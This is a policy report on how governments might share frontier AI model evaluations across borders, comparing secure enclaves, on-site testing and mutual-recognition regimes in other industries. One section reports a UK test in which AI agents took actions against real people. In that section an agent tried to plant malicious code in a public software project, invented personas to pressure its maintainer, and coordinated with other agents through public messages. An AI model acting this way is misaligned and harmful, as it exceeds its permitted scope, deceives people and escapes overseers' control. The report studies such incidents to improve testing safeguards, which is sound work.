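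It also gives the partner little to check. In the Network's pilot, the institutes could explain their different scores only by reading each other's code and the model's answers. If they had exchanged only findings, they would have known that their scores differed but not why. If they had also used different questions, they might not have noticed the fault.

### Testing on the developer's premises

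In a strict version of on-site testing, the developer approves each visitor, provides the computers and checks any notes before the visitor leaves. Transluce's six weeks inside OpenAI are a private-sector example. Visitors can study the model's internals and question the people who built it, which remote access cannot fully replace.

Evaluators who can read a model's internals learn the most, and security checks cannot stop them from leaving with what they remember. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when outsiders have this access. They recommend logging each session, using computers that cannot export files, and following a checklist to close accounts when the work ends.

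A British tester who copies a design in California to sell it has acted on American soil, so the developer avoids the territorial problem with the Economic Espionage Act. But showing controlled technology to that tester is a deemed export and may need a licence.

Visiting evaluators run their questions on the developer's machines, so their institute gives up control of those questions and should leave its most hazardous ones at home. A partner institute that sent no one would have to rely on a summary the developer had cleared. Two institutes could avoid this by sending a mixed team, whose members would see the same evidence. But places are scarce and time is short. AISI's quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report, and its most intensive tests can take several weeks.

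CAISI's May 2026 agreements also allow the American government to bring the model to its own premises. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), evaluators from other agencies join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. A British tester would need American permission to join a classified test.

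### A sealed computing environment

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip designed to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. It also produces a signed statement of which software it is running. If a model is tested on private questions inside an enclave, the model's owner doesn't have to reveal the model to the owner of the questions, who can also keep the questions private.

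Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from AISI and Anthropic. It had four steps:

1. Each side put its material on its own server, with a fake copy that had the same structure.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using only the fake copies, and set rules for who would receive the output.
3. Both sides read the code and the rules, checked the enclave's signed statement and approved the test.
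4. The servers sent the real material to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the approved researcher, erased what remained and shut down.

The "real" material in the exercise consisted of public stand-ins. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing. People spent most of the time agreeing on what to run.

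In August 2026 Google DeepMind repeated the idea with material that was actually secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first double-blind test of a proprietary model. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its own unreleased questions, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

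The pilot is good evidence that the method can work across borders, because Singapore's institute was a foreign evaluator of an American company's model. But it was a modest test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model that had been on sale for about a year, so there was no unannounced product to hide.

CAISI began its own work with OpenMined five months earlier. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), dated 27 March, announced research into testing AI when the model, data or questions must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. The partners planned to use PySyft, the OpenMined software behind both trials, and to apply what they learned to voluntary standards. OpenMined does not name CAISI among the participants in the August pilot, and CAISI did not appear to have published any results by early December, so much less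 is public about this project than about the work in Singapore.

Sealed testing can support detailed analysis when testers know in advance what they want to ask. In a separate project, OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, an outside evaluator analysed a developer's private training data by writing code against an imitation of it and submitting the code to the developer. Few developers would hand over the data itself. Sealed testing works poorly for exploration, because an expert attacking a safeguard has to read each answer before choosing the next attempt, and some of those answers might be dangerous.

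The signed statement can show a partner institute that the agreed code ran, so nobody could change the test unnoticed, but it cannot show that the code was sound. The faulty program behind Singapore's first score in the 2024 pilot would have passed this check, because it ran exactly as written. To catch such a fault, the partner would have to read some of the answers.

Both sides must also trust the chip and whoever verifies its statement. In 2024 the verifiers were Nvidia and Microsoft. In August 2026 the enclave ran on Google's own cloud. The design should keep Google out, but a government with classified questions might reasonably want another host. Trask and colleagues warn that timing signals between large groups of chips could reveal details of a model. Their trial also left the model's architecture visible. These problems matter more for the biggest models, which need many chips.

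Sending an American model's weights to an enclave in London may count as an export, even if no one there can read them. Keeping the enclave in the United States avoids that, but the British evaluators then have to send their questions there.

### Rehearsing on an open model

Partners can settle disagreements about method on a model that anyone can download before they test an unreleased one. They share all their code, practice questions and answers, and work out why their scores differ. Each institute then applies the agreed method to the unreleased model under its own agreement with the developer, and shares only its scores.

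The Network's exercises have in effect been the first half of this. AISI's practices would suit the second half, since it writes its methods and a draft report before it receives a model. It has also considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", a similar model that is available earlier.

Rehearsal takes few resources and needs no new law. But the secret model may behave differently from the rehearsal model, as the early version of o1 did with software tools. A method fixed during rehearsal would have understated what that version could do, and changing the method afterwards means using one the partner has not checked.

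Combining rehearsal with a sealed environment would fix part of this. The partners would find faults in the code on an open model, and the enclave's signed statement would later show that the same code had run on the secret model. This would work for large sets of fixed questions, but institutes would still need hosted accounts or a visit to test attacks on safeguards.

### The British test that reached real people

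Evaluators can also do harm without leaking anything. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents had been solving a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and with the developers' cyber filters switched off.

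AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

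AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found that they had caused no real-world harm. It admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Some instructions were also wrong and led agents to believe the challenge could not be solved within the rules.

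Rehearsal on a weaker model might well have missed the danger, since almost all the actions came from one very capable model. A sealed environment with no internet connection would have prevented them, but the test would also have measured less of what a real attacker could do.

An agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused what it had left. An agent with internet access could publish a partner's private test questions in the same way, and no confidentiality agreement would deter it.

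The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume after three changes, made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI now controls internet access more tightly, monitors tests as they run and has reassessed how it designs them. In its incident report, AISI had promised monitoring that could block an agent in the act, and checks that each task could be solved as intended. The safeguards are sensible, but these are AISI's own claims about its work. In August it said it intended to ask METR for an independent review, which would give a foreign partner better grounds for confidence.

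### What a partner would need to know, and who would answer

AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, contacted others who were affected and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. The report does not mention telling any foreign institute. A partner that learned of the incident from the press would have gone about a week without knowing, perhaps while running similar tests on the same models.

Within a day, a partner would need to know:

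- which model was involved, which safeguards were off and what internet access it had, so that the partner could stop similar tests
- whether the agents could reach the partner's test questions, logins or systems
- whether they had targeted anyone in the partner's country
- which accounts, files and messages they had left online

An explanation of the causes could follow later; AISI published a further study of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. AISI would not need to send the partner its private challenge or a working attack. The 24-hour duty to report leaks, proposed above for a US–UK agreement, should therefore also cover harm to outsiders.

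Developers would have to agree to warnings beforehand, because an honest warning reveals confidential information. In August AISI named two models and described their settings, although a minister had earlier refused to list the models under test.

Because AISI is part of a government department, a victim would normally claim against the British government. Criminal charges against the staff would be unlikely, because Britain's Computer Misuse Act punishes people who know the access is unauthorised.

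In an English civil court, the government would be more exposed to liability than after a leak. AISI's testers were doing their jobs when they gave the agents internet access, so the government would be legally responsible for any carelessness on their part. The Morrisons auditor, by contrast, acted on a private grudge. A claimant would still have to prove a loss.

An American victim who sued Britain in a US court would probably lose. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected a home computer with spyware. A federal appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. Britain could make the same argument about an agent that AISI had launched from London. The US government could raise the matter with Britain but would not have to.

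Joint tests make blame harder to assign. If a partner had written the faulty instructions and AISI had run the agents, each could blame the other. Before each test, the partners should name one institute to run the agents, have the power to stop them and compensate outsiders for any harm. That institute could then recover a share of the compensation from a partner whose mistake contributed. A private evaluator in that role would need insurance, since a small non-profit could not pay a large claim.

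## How mutual recognition works in other fields

For years, countries have relied on each other's tests and inspections of laboratories, security products, chemicals and medicines. In all of these fields, the testers and inspectors see companies' confidential information.

In each system, every member country supervises its own testers, and the other members check that it does this properly. A member that fails the check can lose its recognition, and its laboratories or factories then lose an advantage in foreign markets.

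### Laboratory accreditation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. It sets requirements for staff, equipment, methods, records and impartiality, and it covers laboratories as different as those that test drinking water for lead and those that test car brakes. A laboratory applies to an accreditation body, such as Britain's UKAS, whose assessors visit, watch the staff at work and list the tests the laboratory can do competently. Accreditation covers only the listed tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead is not automatically accredited to measure pesticides.

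The accreditation bodies recognise each other's decisions. If a Japanese body has accredited a laboratory in Osaka, UKAS treats that accreditation as equivalent to its own, and a British importer may be able to use the Osaka report without paying for a second test.

The standard's confidentiality clause would suit an AI developer fairly well. IECEx, a certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the text. The laboratory is responsible, "through legally enforceable commitments", for all information it obtains or creates during its work, which includes its own findings as well as the customer's documents. It must tell the customer in advance what it intends to publish, and must normally warn the customer if a law compels it to release something. Contractors and visiting outsiders must also keep the information secret.

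But the standard is not a law. A customer whose secrets leak has to sue under a contract, which is harder if the laboratory is abroad. The clause also leaves practical questions open. European Accreditation's *40.6 Question on Confidentiality by using common computer platforms* deals with whether a company that shares a computer system with a laboratory may see the names of the laboratory's customers. A customer's name alone could be sensitive if the laboratory is testing an unannounced product.

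Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation. A team from other countries' bodies examines the files and accompanies local assessors on real assessments to see whether they notice what they should. *International recognition*, from IAAC, the association for the Americas, explains that a new body must pass an evaluation by a regional group and then another every four years. European Accreditation, Europe's regional group, has 47 members according to its *EA Report to Global ACI and REGIONS June 2026* (2026), which also reports on its peer evaluations to the global organisation.

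That global organisation is new. Until the end of 2025 there were two, one mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies (ILAC) and one for bodies that certify products and management systems (IAF). According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, they decided to merge in October 2019, legally established the new organisation in October 2024 and admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced that it had begun full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from BIPM, the international bureau for measurement standards, confirms that the new organisation has taken over both roles. The merger took more than six years, even though most national bodies already worked in both fields and the new organisation inherited the old procedures.

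An accreditation body can suspend a laboratory for one kind of test or for all of them. If an accreditation body fails its own evaluation, the other bodies can suspend it, and every laboratory it has accredited then loses some international acceptance, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives good laboratories a reason to want a strict accreditation body in their own country.

Peer evaluation is two steps removed from the laboratory bench and can miss dishonesty there. In 2017 it emerged that staff at Randox Testing Services, an accredited forensic laboratory in Manchester, had apparently manipulated data in drug tests, and the authorities had to review about 10,000 criminal cases. An assessor who visits on an agreed date and samples the work may miss an employee who alters results on other days, and would be no more likely to catch one who copies files.

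The arrangement also binds only the accreditation bodies. A government that has not promised to accept foreign test reports may still insist on its own, although IAAC describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

### Security products under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A vendor writes a document stating what the product protects against. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), more than 30 countries accept each other's certificates, up to a limit.

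Countries can join without running tests. As of 2021, 17 members issued certificates and the others only accepted them, according to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022). Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still recognises other members'. A country that wants to start issuing them must let experts from existing members observe its work on a real evaluation. After that, experts from other members reassess it about every five years. If it fails, it can lose the right to issue recognised certificates and stay in the arrangement only to accept them.

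Laboratories see source code, chip designs and other closely guarded vendor material, and very little of it crosses a border. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, writes that the vendor's security claims and a certification report are public, while the laboratory's detailed technical report goes only to the national authority. A buyer in another country therefore has to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence for it. Patel used to work at a licensed American laboratory and excluded all clients, verdicts and internal documents from the study.

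Secrecy can also block an evaluation. American rules require evidence that a product's random numbers are unpredictable, because its encryption keys depend on them. The random number generator is often inside a chip made by another company, which may refuse to document it even for the product's vendor.

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. A vendor can exclude the features customers use most from the evaluation, and in practice the certificate lapses with the next software update. Yet an evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. atsec (2012), a company that runs evaluation laboratories, pointed out that the main economic argument for recognition is sharing that cost among many national markets. Nobody seems to have measured the total saving.

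Researchers have documented the failures much better. Patel describes a certified device for entering card PINs that attackers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) lists several flaws in highly certified products, including some that let attackers recover private keys. The researchers had to write software to match 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities, because the certificates do not show which products a newly discovered flaw affects. In 2024 a researcher published a weakness in a cryptographic library made by the chip company Infineon. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

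A flaw in a certified product does not prove that the laboratory was careless, since certification does not guarantee that a product has no flaws. The Infineon case is more troubling because 80 evaluations missed the same flaw. If laboratories use similar methods, or reuse each other's results for a shared component, 80 evaluations provide much less reassurance than 80 independent ones would.

Laboratories also have an incentive to be lenient. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory known for finding problems may lose customers to a more lenient one. Recognition makes this worse, because a vendor can choose a lenient laboratory in any member country and sell the product in all of them.

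### Why members cut recognition back in 2014

The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require more evidence from the vendor and deeper analysis by the laboratory. Until 2014, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4.

In September 2012 the arrangement's management committee met in Paris and agreed that members would instead write shared requirements for each type of product, called collaborative protection profiles, and test products against those. They would recognise other certificates only up to EAL2. According to the statement from that meeting, CCRA (2012), every member expected the shared profiles to help produce repeatable and comparable results, but two disagreed with the EAL2 limit.

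In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, who headed the company's German laboratory, concluded that some countries no longer trusted others' certificates at the old levels. A reader replied that the real problem was cost and delay, and that a vendor might have stopped selling a product by the time a laboratory finished evaluating it. Both explanations are plausible, and they support each other because a government has little reason to wait for a certificate it doubts.

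Krummeck objected that no checklist could be detailed enough, because products differ even within one category, and that good evaluators, like doctors, need experience and judgement. Two laboratories are more likely to agree if they follow the same detailed instructions, but those instructions may leave out an unusual attack that a skilled evaluator would have tried.

The shared profiles were slow to write. A year after the Paris meeting, someone who had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems could not find a single shared profile (atsec, 2013). The members still put the new limits into a revised arrangement in 2014, with transitional rules for older certificates.

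*Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, explains that when a certificate is above the limit, other members still recognise it up to the limit. A German certificate at EAL5 with no shared profile therefore counts as EAL2 in Japan.

The United States went further at home by dropping the levels. It requires a product to match an American-approved profile exactly, and uses those profiles to decide what it may buy for national security systems. As a rough indication of the effect, atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that the company has completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian authorities, and that 52 of those products have appeared on the American list. These figures do not give a rejection rate, because some vendors may never have wanted to be listed.

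In the 2022 survey, 45.9% of participants agreed that countries where their products were sold did not fully recognise each other's certificates. One vendor complained that the American authority listed a product for two years while Canada listed it for five.

European countries kept deeper recognition among themselves, especially for smart cards, whose evaluators share detailed methods of attack. The EU has since given this a legal basis through its own certification scheme, EUCC. atsec reports that from March 2026 the EU's national authorities could no longer issue new certificates under their old schemes. Private companies can now certify products under EUCC if they have accreditation and official authorisation. atsec's certification company has approved two laboratories that belong to atsec. The rules allow this, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust the resulting certificates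 would want to know how the certification company and the laboratories stay independent of each other.

### Chemical safety data

In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals and medicines for many manufacturers, had falsified results. Governments responded with rules called good laboratory practice, which require a laboratory to plan each study in advance and keep records that let an inspector reconstruct it.

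The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, built a recognition system on those rules. Its 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data binds its members. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical using the OECD's published test methods and good laboratory practice, the authorities in every other member country must accept the data when they assess the chemical.

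Regulators who accept a foreign study can still draw their own conclusions from it. Suppose a Japanese laboratory finds that a pesticide harms rats only at high doses. American regulators have to accept the study as evidence and may not demand that the manufacturer repeat it, but they can still ban the pesticide. The promise to accept foreign studies is easier to keep because each government still decides which products its citizens use.

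Each country has a monitoring authority that inspects its laboratories. About every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit the authority, accompany its staff on a laboratory inspection and report to an OECD working group. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) notes that between visits, a country with doubts about a foreign laboratory can ask the local authority to inspect it. Regulators thus avoid the cost of sending their own inspectors and the problem of exercising power on another country's territory.

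The authorities share little confidential material. They tell each other which laboratories they have inspected and whether those laboratories complied. An inspection report goes only to regulators, the laboratory and, where appropriate, the company that paid for the study, unless the authority has removed the commercial secrets from it. The regulators who assess a chemical need the test data itself, but they get the data directly from the company that wants to sell the chemical.

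Countries outside the OECD can join the system, and Singapore, India, Brazil and South Africa have done so. A newcomer starts with provisional status, during which it must accept members' data but they need not accept its own. The evaluation that ends this period is the system's strongest check, because a country that fails has already accepted members' data and gained little in return. Existing members are harder to deal with. Other countries can refuse data from laboratories that nobody has properly monitored, but the decision gives them no quick way to expel an OECD member.

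This system has the best savings estimate of the four. The OECD calculated in 2019 that its programme on chemicals and related hazards saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* breaks this figure down into savings of €317.87 million and costs of €8.835 million, so each euro spent saved about €36. Laboratories also needed 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

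The estimate covers the whole programme, not just the acceptance of data, which is its main part. The OECD was evaluating its own work, using surveys of governments and companies, and nobody can observe how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated. It reported a 75% rise in savings since 2010, but about €61 million of the new figure is for biocides, which the earlier figure left out. Without biocides, the rise is about 40%. The estimate leaves out medicines, though, where a single set of tests can cost millions and the savings are probably large.

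Inspections do not catch everything here either. In 2019 animal welfare campaigners released undercover film from LPT, a German testing company that worked under good laboratory practice rules, and former employees alleged that it had altered results. The authorities' routine inspections had not brought the allegations to light. Hamburg withdrew the company's permission to keep animals early the next year.

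### Drug-factory inspections

The United States and the EU each inspect the factories that make their medicines, and for a long time both sent inspectors to many of the same ones. In 1998 they signed an agreement to rely on each other's inspections. The agreement gave them three years to establish that their systems were equivalent, but the FDA did not recognise the European authorities as a group in that time.

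Two changes made a second attempt possible. The 2012 law that allowed the FDA to share trade secrets with trusted foreign regulators also let it rely on inspections by foreign authorities it had found capable. Capability was an easier standard to meet than equivalence, because a foreign authority could use different procedures as long as its inspections were good enough to show whether a factory met American requirements.

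The assessment began in May 2014. The EU has no single inspectorate for medicines, so the FDA had to assess each of the 28 member countries at the time. European inspectorates already audited one another, and FDA staff observed those audits instead of creating a new process. They also reviewed each country's laws, training, inspection reports and conflict-of-interest rules. The EU meanwhile assessed the FDA and accepted it in June 2017.

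The two sides signed a revised agreement in early 2017. When it took effect that November, the FDA had accepted eight countries, including Britain, France and Italy. The FDA added the others in groups. Germany, where regional governments carry out the inspections, was among the last, and Slovakia completed the list in July 2019. The assessment took a little over five years and ended 21 years after the first agreement.

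Adding countries one by one let Britain and France start benefiting in 2017 without waiting for Slovakia, and it prevented weak authorities from being recognised just because their neighbours were strong. After Britain left the EU, it and the United States continued the arrangement under a separate agreement from January 2021.

The agreement covers inspections of how factories make medicines, but the two sides still decide separately whether to approve each medicine. The first phase excluded vaccines for people and medicines made from blood plasma. Either side may use the other's reports on factories in other parts of the world, such as India and China, but does not have to. Each keeps the right to inspect any factory itself, and can suspend its recognition of an authority whose work declines.

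Inspectors' reports describe manufacturing processes in detail, so governments share more confidential information under this system than under the other three. The system therefore depended on the FDA's new legal power and the secrecy commitments that go with it.

The main aim of the arrangement was to free inspectors for riskier factories elsewhere. There is no widely cited estimate of the money saved. In 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped most foreign travel, the FDA used European reports in place of some visits it could not make.

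### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on each other for longer than regulators in most fields. The manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and other countries approve it after a limited review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and regulators in Europe and elsewhere accepted it.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU's regulator did so a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had done so.

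Investigations then found little independent checking. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, as American law allowed. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that the documents given to the FAA contained no evaluation of the software as a complete system. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so several approvals rested on one company's analysis.

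The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. European officials carried out their own review and test flights and approved it two months later with some extra conditions. Chinese airlines did not resume 737 MAX passenger flights until January 2023, and by then trade tensions between the United States and China may have mattered as much as safety.

The agreements between the regulators survived, and Europe still accepts much of the FAA's work. But European officials, who had withdrawn their trust within days, took almost two years to restore it for one aircraft, and they have continued to examine Boeing's later aircraft, such as the 777X, more closely themselves.

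### Conditions that the successes share

The systems that work have four features in common:

1. Members use a written test standard that is stable and precise enough for two competent laboratories to reach the same result.
2. Members check one another before recognition begins and at regular intervals afterwards.
3. Members accept a defined piece of work, such as a test result or an inspection, and keep the decisions that follow from it.
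4. A member can refuse a particular result, or act alone in an emergency, without leaving the system.

A list drawn only from successes could mislead, since failed systems might have had the same features. Two failures in these fields partly test the list, and they support the first two conditions. The 1998 drug agreement had a limited scope and a right to refuse, but the regulators never finished checking each other. The Common Criteria members checked one another, but recognition at EAL3 and EAL4 failed because the results depended too much on each evaluator's judgement.

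The 737 MAX is a harder case, because the regulators had detailed standards, long experience of each other and the right to refuse. That right limited the harm after the second crash but did not prevent the first. The regulators lacked a check that reached the people doing the analysis, who worked for Boeing. A visit to a foreign regulator's head office is therefore a weak check if that regulator has delegated the work.

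Limited scope is what persuades governments to join. Every system leaves the most political decision at home.

| System | Does it bind governments? | What members accept | What each still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accreditation | No | Other bodies' findings that a laboratory is competent | Whether the law requires a local test |
| Common Criteria | No | Security certificates, up to a limit | What to buy, especially for classified systems |
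| Chemical safety data | Yes | Test data | Whether to allow the chemical |
| Drug-factory inspections | Yes | Inspection findings | Whether to approve the medicine, and whether to inspect the factory again |
| Aircraft certification | Yes, between the EU and the US | Much of the home regulator's technical work | Whether the aircraft may fly in its airspace |

Whether an agreement binds governments seems to matter less than one might expect. The chemical system is binding and has the best evidence of savings, but the accreditation system has spread much further without binding any government. A binding promise matters most when a government might otherwise demand a local test to protect its own industry. Binding agreements still need checks, as the first drug agreement showed.

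The conditions also conflict with each other. A precise and stable standard makes results easy to compare, but a product may change faster than the standard, as happened with security software. Evaluating AI models is an extreme case, since a test can become too easy within months. Frequent checks on members build confidence, but they use inspectors and money that recognition was supposed to save.

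Secrecy makes the checks harder. In most of these systems, members exchange a verdict or a list of approved laboratories, and the companies' secrets stay in the country where the testing took place. This prevents many leaks, but it also means that foreign regulators cannot check the confidential documents for mistakes. The usual compromise is peer evaluation, in which a few named outsiders visit an authority, see a sample of confidential files there under a promise of secrecy, and take home only an opinion about that authority.

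If a laboratory leaks a secret, a client abroad can complain to the laboratory's accreditation body or monitoring authority, which can suspend the laboratory. But none of these systems compensates the secret's owner or punishes an employee who sells a secret and leaves.

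## Accrediting AI evaluators across borders

A state can recognise an evaluator's status only if another state has granted one. As of December 2026, no government appears to accredit people or firms specifically to test frontier models. Several bodies accredit related work, and Britain and the United States run older schemes for researchers who use confidential government statistics. Those researchers make binding promises of secrecy, the part of the schemes an AI developer would care about most.

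### What there is to recognise now

Britain has done the most planning for certifying and accrediting AI evaluators. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise standards among the firms that check AI systems: certifying individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as bias audits, or accrediting whole firms. The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market "not yet mature enough" for the other two. Few technical standards existed for judging firms. Some training bodies already offered certificates in AI assurance, but UKAS had not accredited any of them.

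The government then formed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an AI auditor needs, with professional certification to follow. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on professional standards, while AISI and the National Physical Laboratory help with measurement. The plan covers more than 500 companies, most of which have no connection to frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for private evaluators, but accept that ministers would first have to widen its remit.

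UKAS has moved faster on a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. UKAS accredits certifiers, who audit companies. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the pilot has finished and certifiers can still apply. A certifier could confirm that a developer has a sound procedure for testing models without testing any models itself. Its certificate would also provide little evidence of whether an outside tester can keep an unreleased model secret.

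The scheme does give an early look at recognition in AI. In March 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) announced that American, British and Dutch accreditors had all approved it to certify against this one standard. All three accreditors belong to the global recognition system for accreditation bodies, so in principle one approval should have been enough. BSI may have sought all three because customers prefer a familiar local mark, or because recognition did not yet cover such a new standard.

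The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) reported in 2025 that its assessors had watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. A firm can therefore hold a British accreditation while doing much of its work in other countries. If it leaked a secret there, UKAS could withdraw the accreditation, but British police could not search its office there.

Singapore has come closer to accrediting model testers. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes a programme to accredit firms that attack a client's AI product to find weaknesses before launch. The AI Verify Foundation, a government-linked non-profit, planned to open it by the third quarter of 2026. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*, accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, partly so that the foundation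 can update the requirements at each renewal. CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, has also written a standard for testing the security of AI systems. SecurityBrief US reports that applicants must show evidence of internal controls as well as technical skill.

These two schemes test some of the right abilities, but they serve hospitals, banks and other buyers of AI products. A developer deciding whether to show an evaluator an unreleased model would want to know who vetted them and what would happen to them after a leak, and a certificate of skill doesn't establish either.

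The United States has no publicly known scheme for accrediting frontier evaluators. CAISI chooses its partners by agreement, and developers also choose their own. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed having the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, which would have been a form of accreditation limited to one state.

In the EU, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise, with some exceptions, to have "adequately qualified" outsiders test their riskiest models. The code expects those outsiders to have expertise and good information security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The developer judges whether an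 evaluator qualifies, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same evaluator, and another government would have no official finding to rely on.

### Sworn researchers and where they may work

The US Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department like CAISI, lets outside researchers with Special Sworn Status study confidential records, including businesses' trade secrets. Applicants must have an approved project, give fingerprints, pass a background investigation and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality.

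A researcher who breaks the oath faces up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) adds that the statute sets a maximum fine of $5,000, which general federal law may raise. A university economist who takes the oath faces a maximum prison sentence five times as long as a CAISI employee does under the Trade Secrets Act. The oath also binds people whom that Act usually does not cover, such as visitors and contractors. If CAISI had a similar power, it could bind a British tester on secondment with more than a contract.

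The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* requires applicants to have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months and to belong to an American institution. They must keep living there during the project and may never work on it from overseas. The bureau suspends the sworn status of anyone who works abroad for three months or more.

The residence rule applies to American citizens too, so an American who has spent the last four years in London cannot qualify. A British citizen who has spent them in Boston can, although foreign applicants wait longer for approval.

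The data stay on servers in Maryland, and the terminals in approved research centres only display them and accept typing and mouse clicks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities*. Officials check every result before it leaves, which takes about six weeks.

British rules are similar. Under the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, public authorities may disclose information for research if the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the researcher, the project and the organisation that handles the data. The data must normally be anonymous. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses information that identifies a person or a company faces up to two years in prison. The Statistics Authority has accredited more than 6,400 researchers.

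The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the best-known of these data services. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* forbids access from outside Britain "in all circumstances". The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation that ran until 23 October, proposed adding a similar rule to the authority's accreditation criteria. Organisations that hold the data would have to limit access to people physically in Britain and try to detect software that disguises a user's location.

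Neither the Census Bureau nor ONS explains its rule in detail. The British proposal comes closest to doing so, with a heading that links acting within the UK to complying with UK law. Three practical reasons probably explain most of the rules.

The most obvious difficulty is arrest. Suppose a sworn researcher moves from Boston to London and publishes an American company's census records. The American offence has no clause on acts abroad, but American courts might still apply it, because since *United States v. Bowman* (1922) they have been more willing to extend laws overseas when those laws protect the government itself. But a British judge would then ask whether Britain could punish someone in the United States for leaking British research data. The British offence has no clause on acts abroad either, so the judge would probably refuse extradition, even though both countries have an offence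 that covers this kind of leak.

A residence rule also makes vetting easier. Census investigators check an applicant's addresses, jobs, travel and references, which they can verify far more easily in the United States than elsewhere. The rule gives them a few recent years of U.S. records to examine.

The last reason is foreign courts. American law forbids using an individual census report as evidence in a legal case without the consent of the person or business that supplied it, but a French judge would have no duty to respect that ban if a copy were in Paris. AI developers similarly worry that a foreign court or parliament may demand documents held by an institute in its country.

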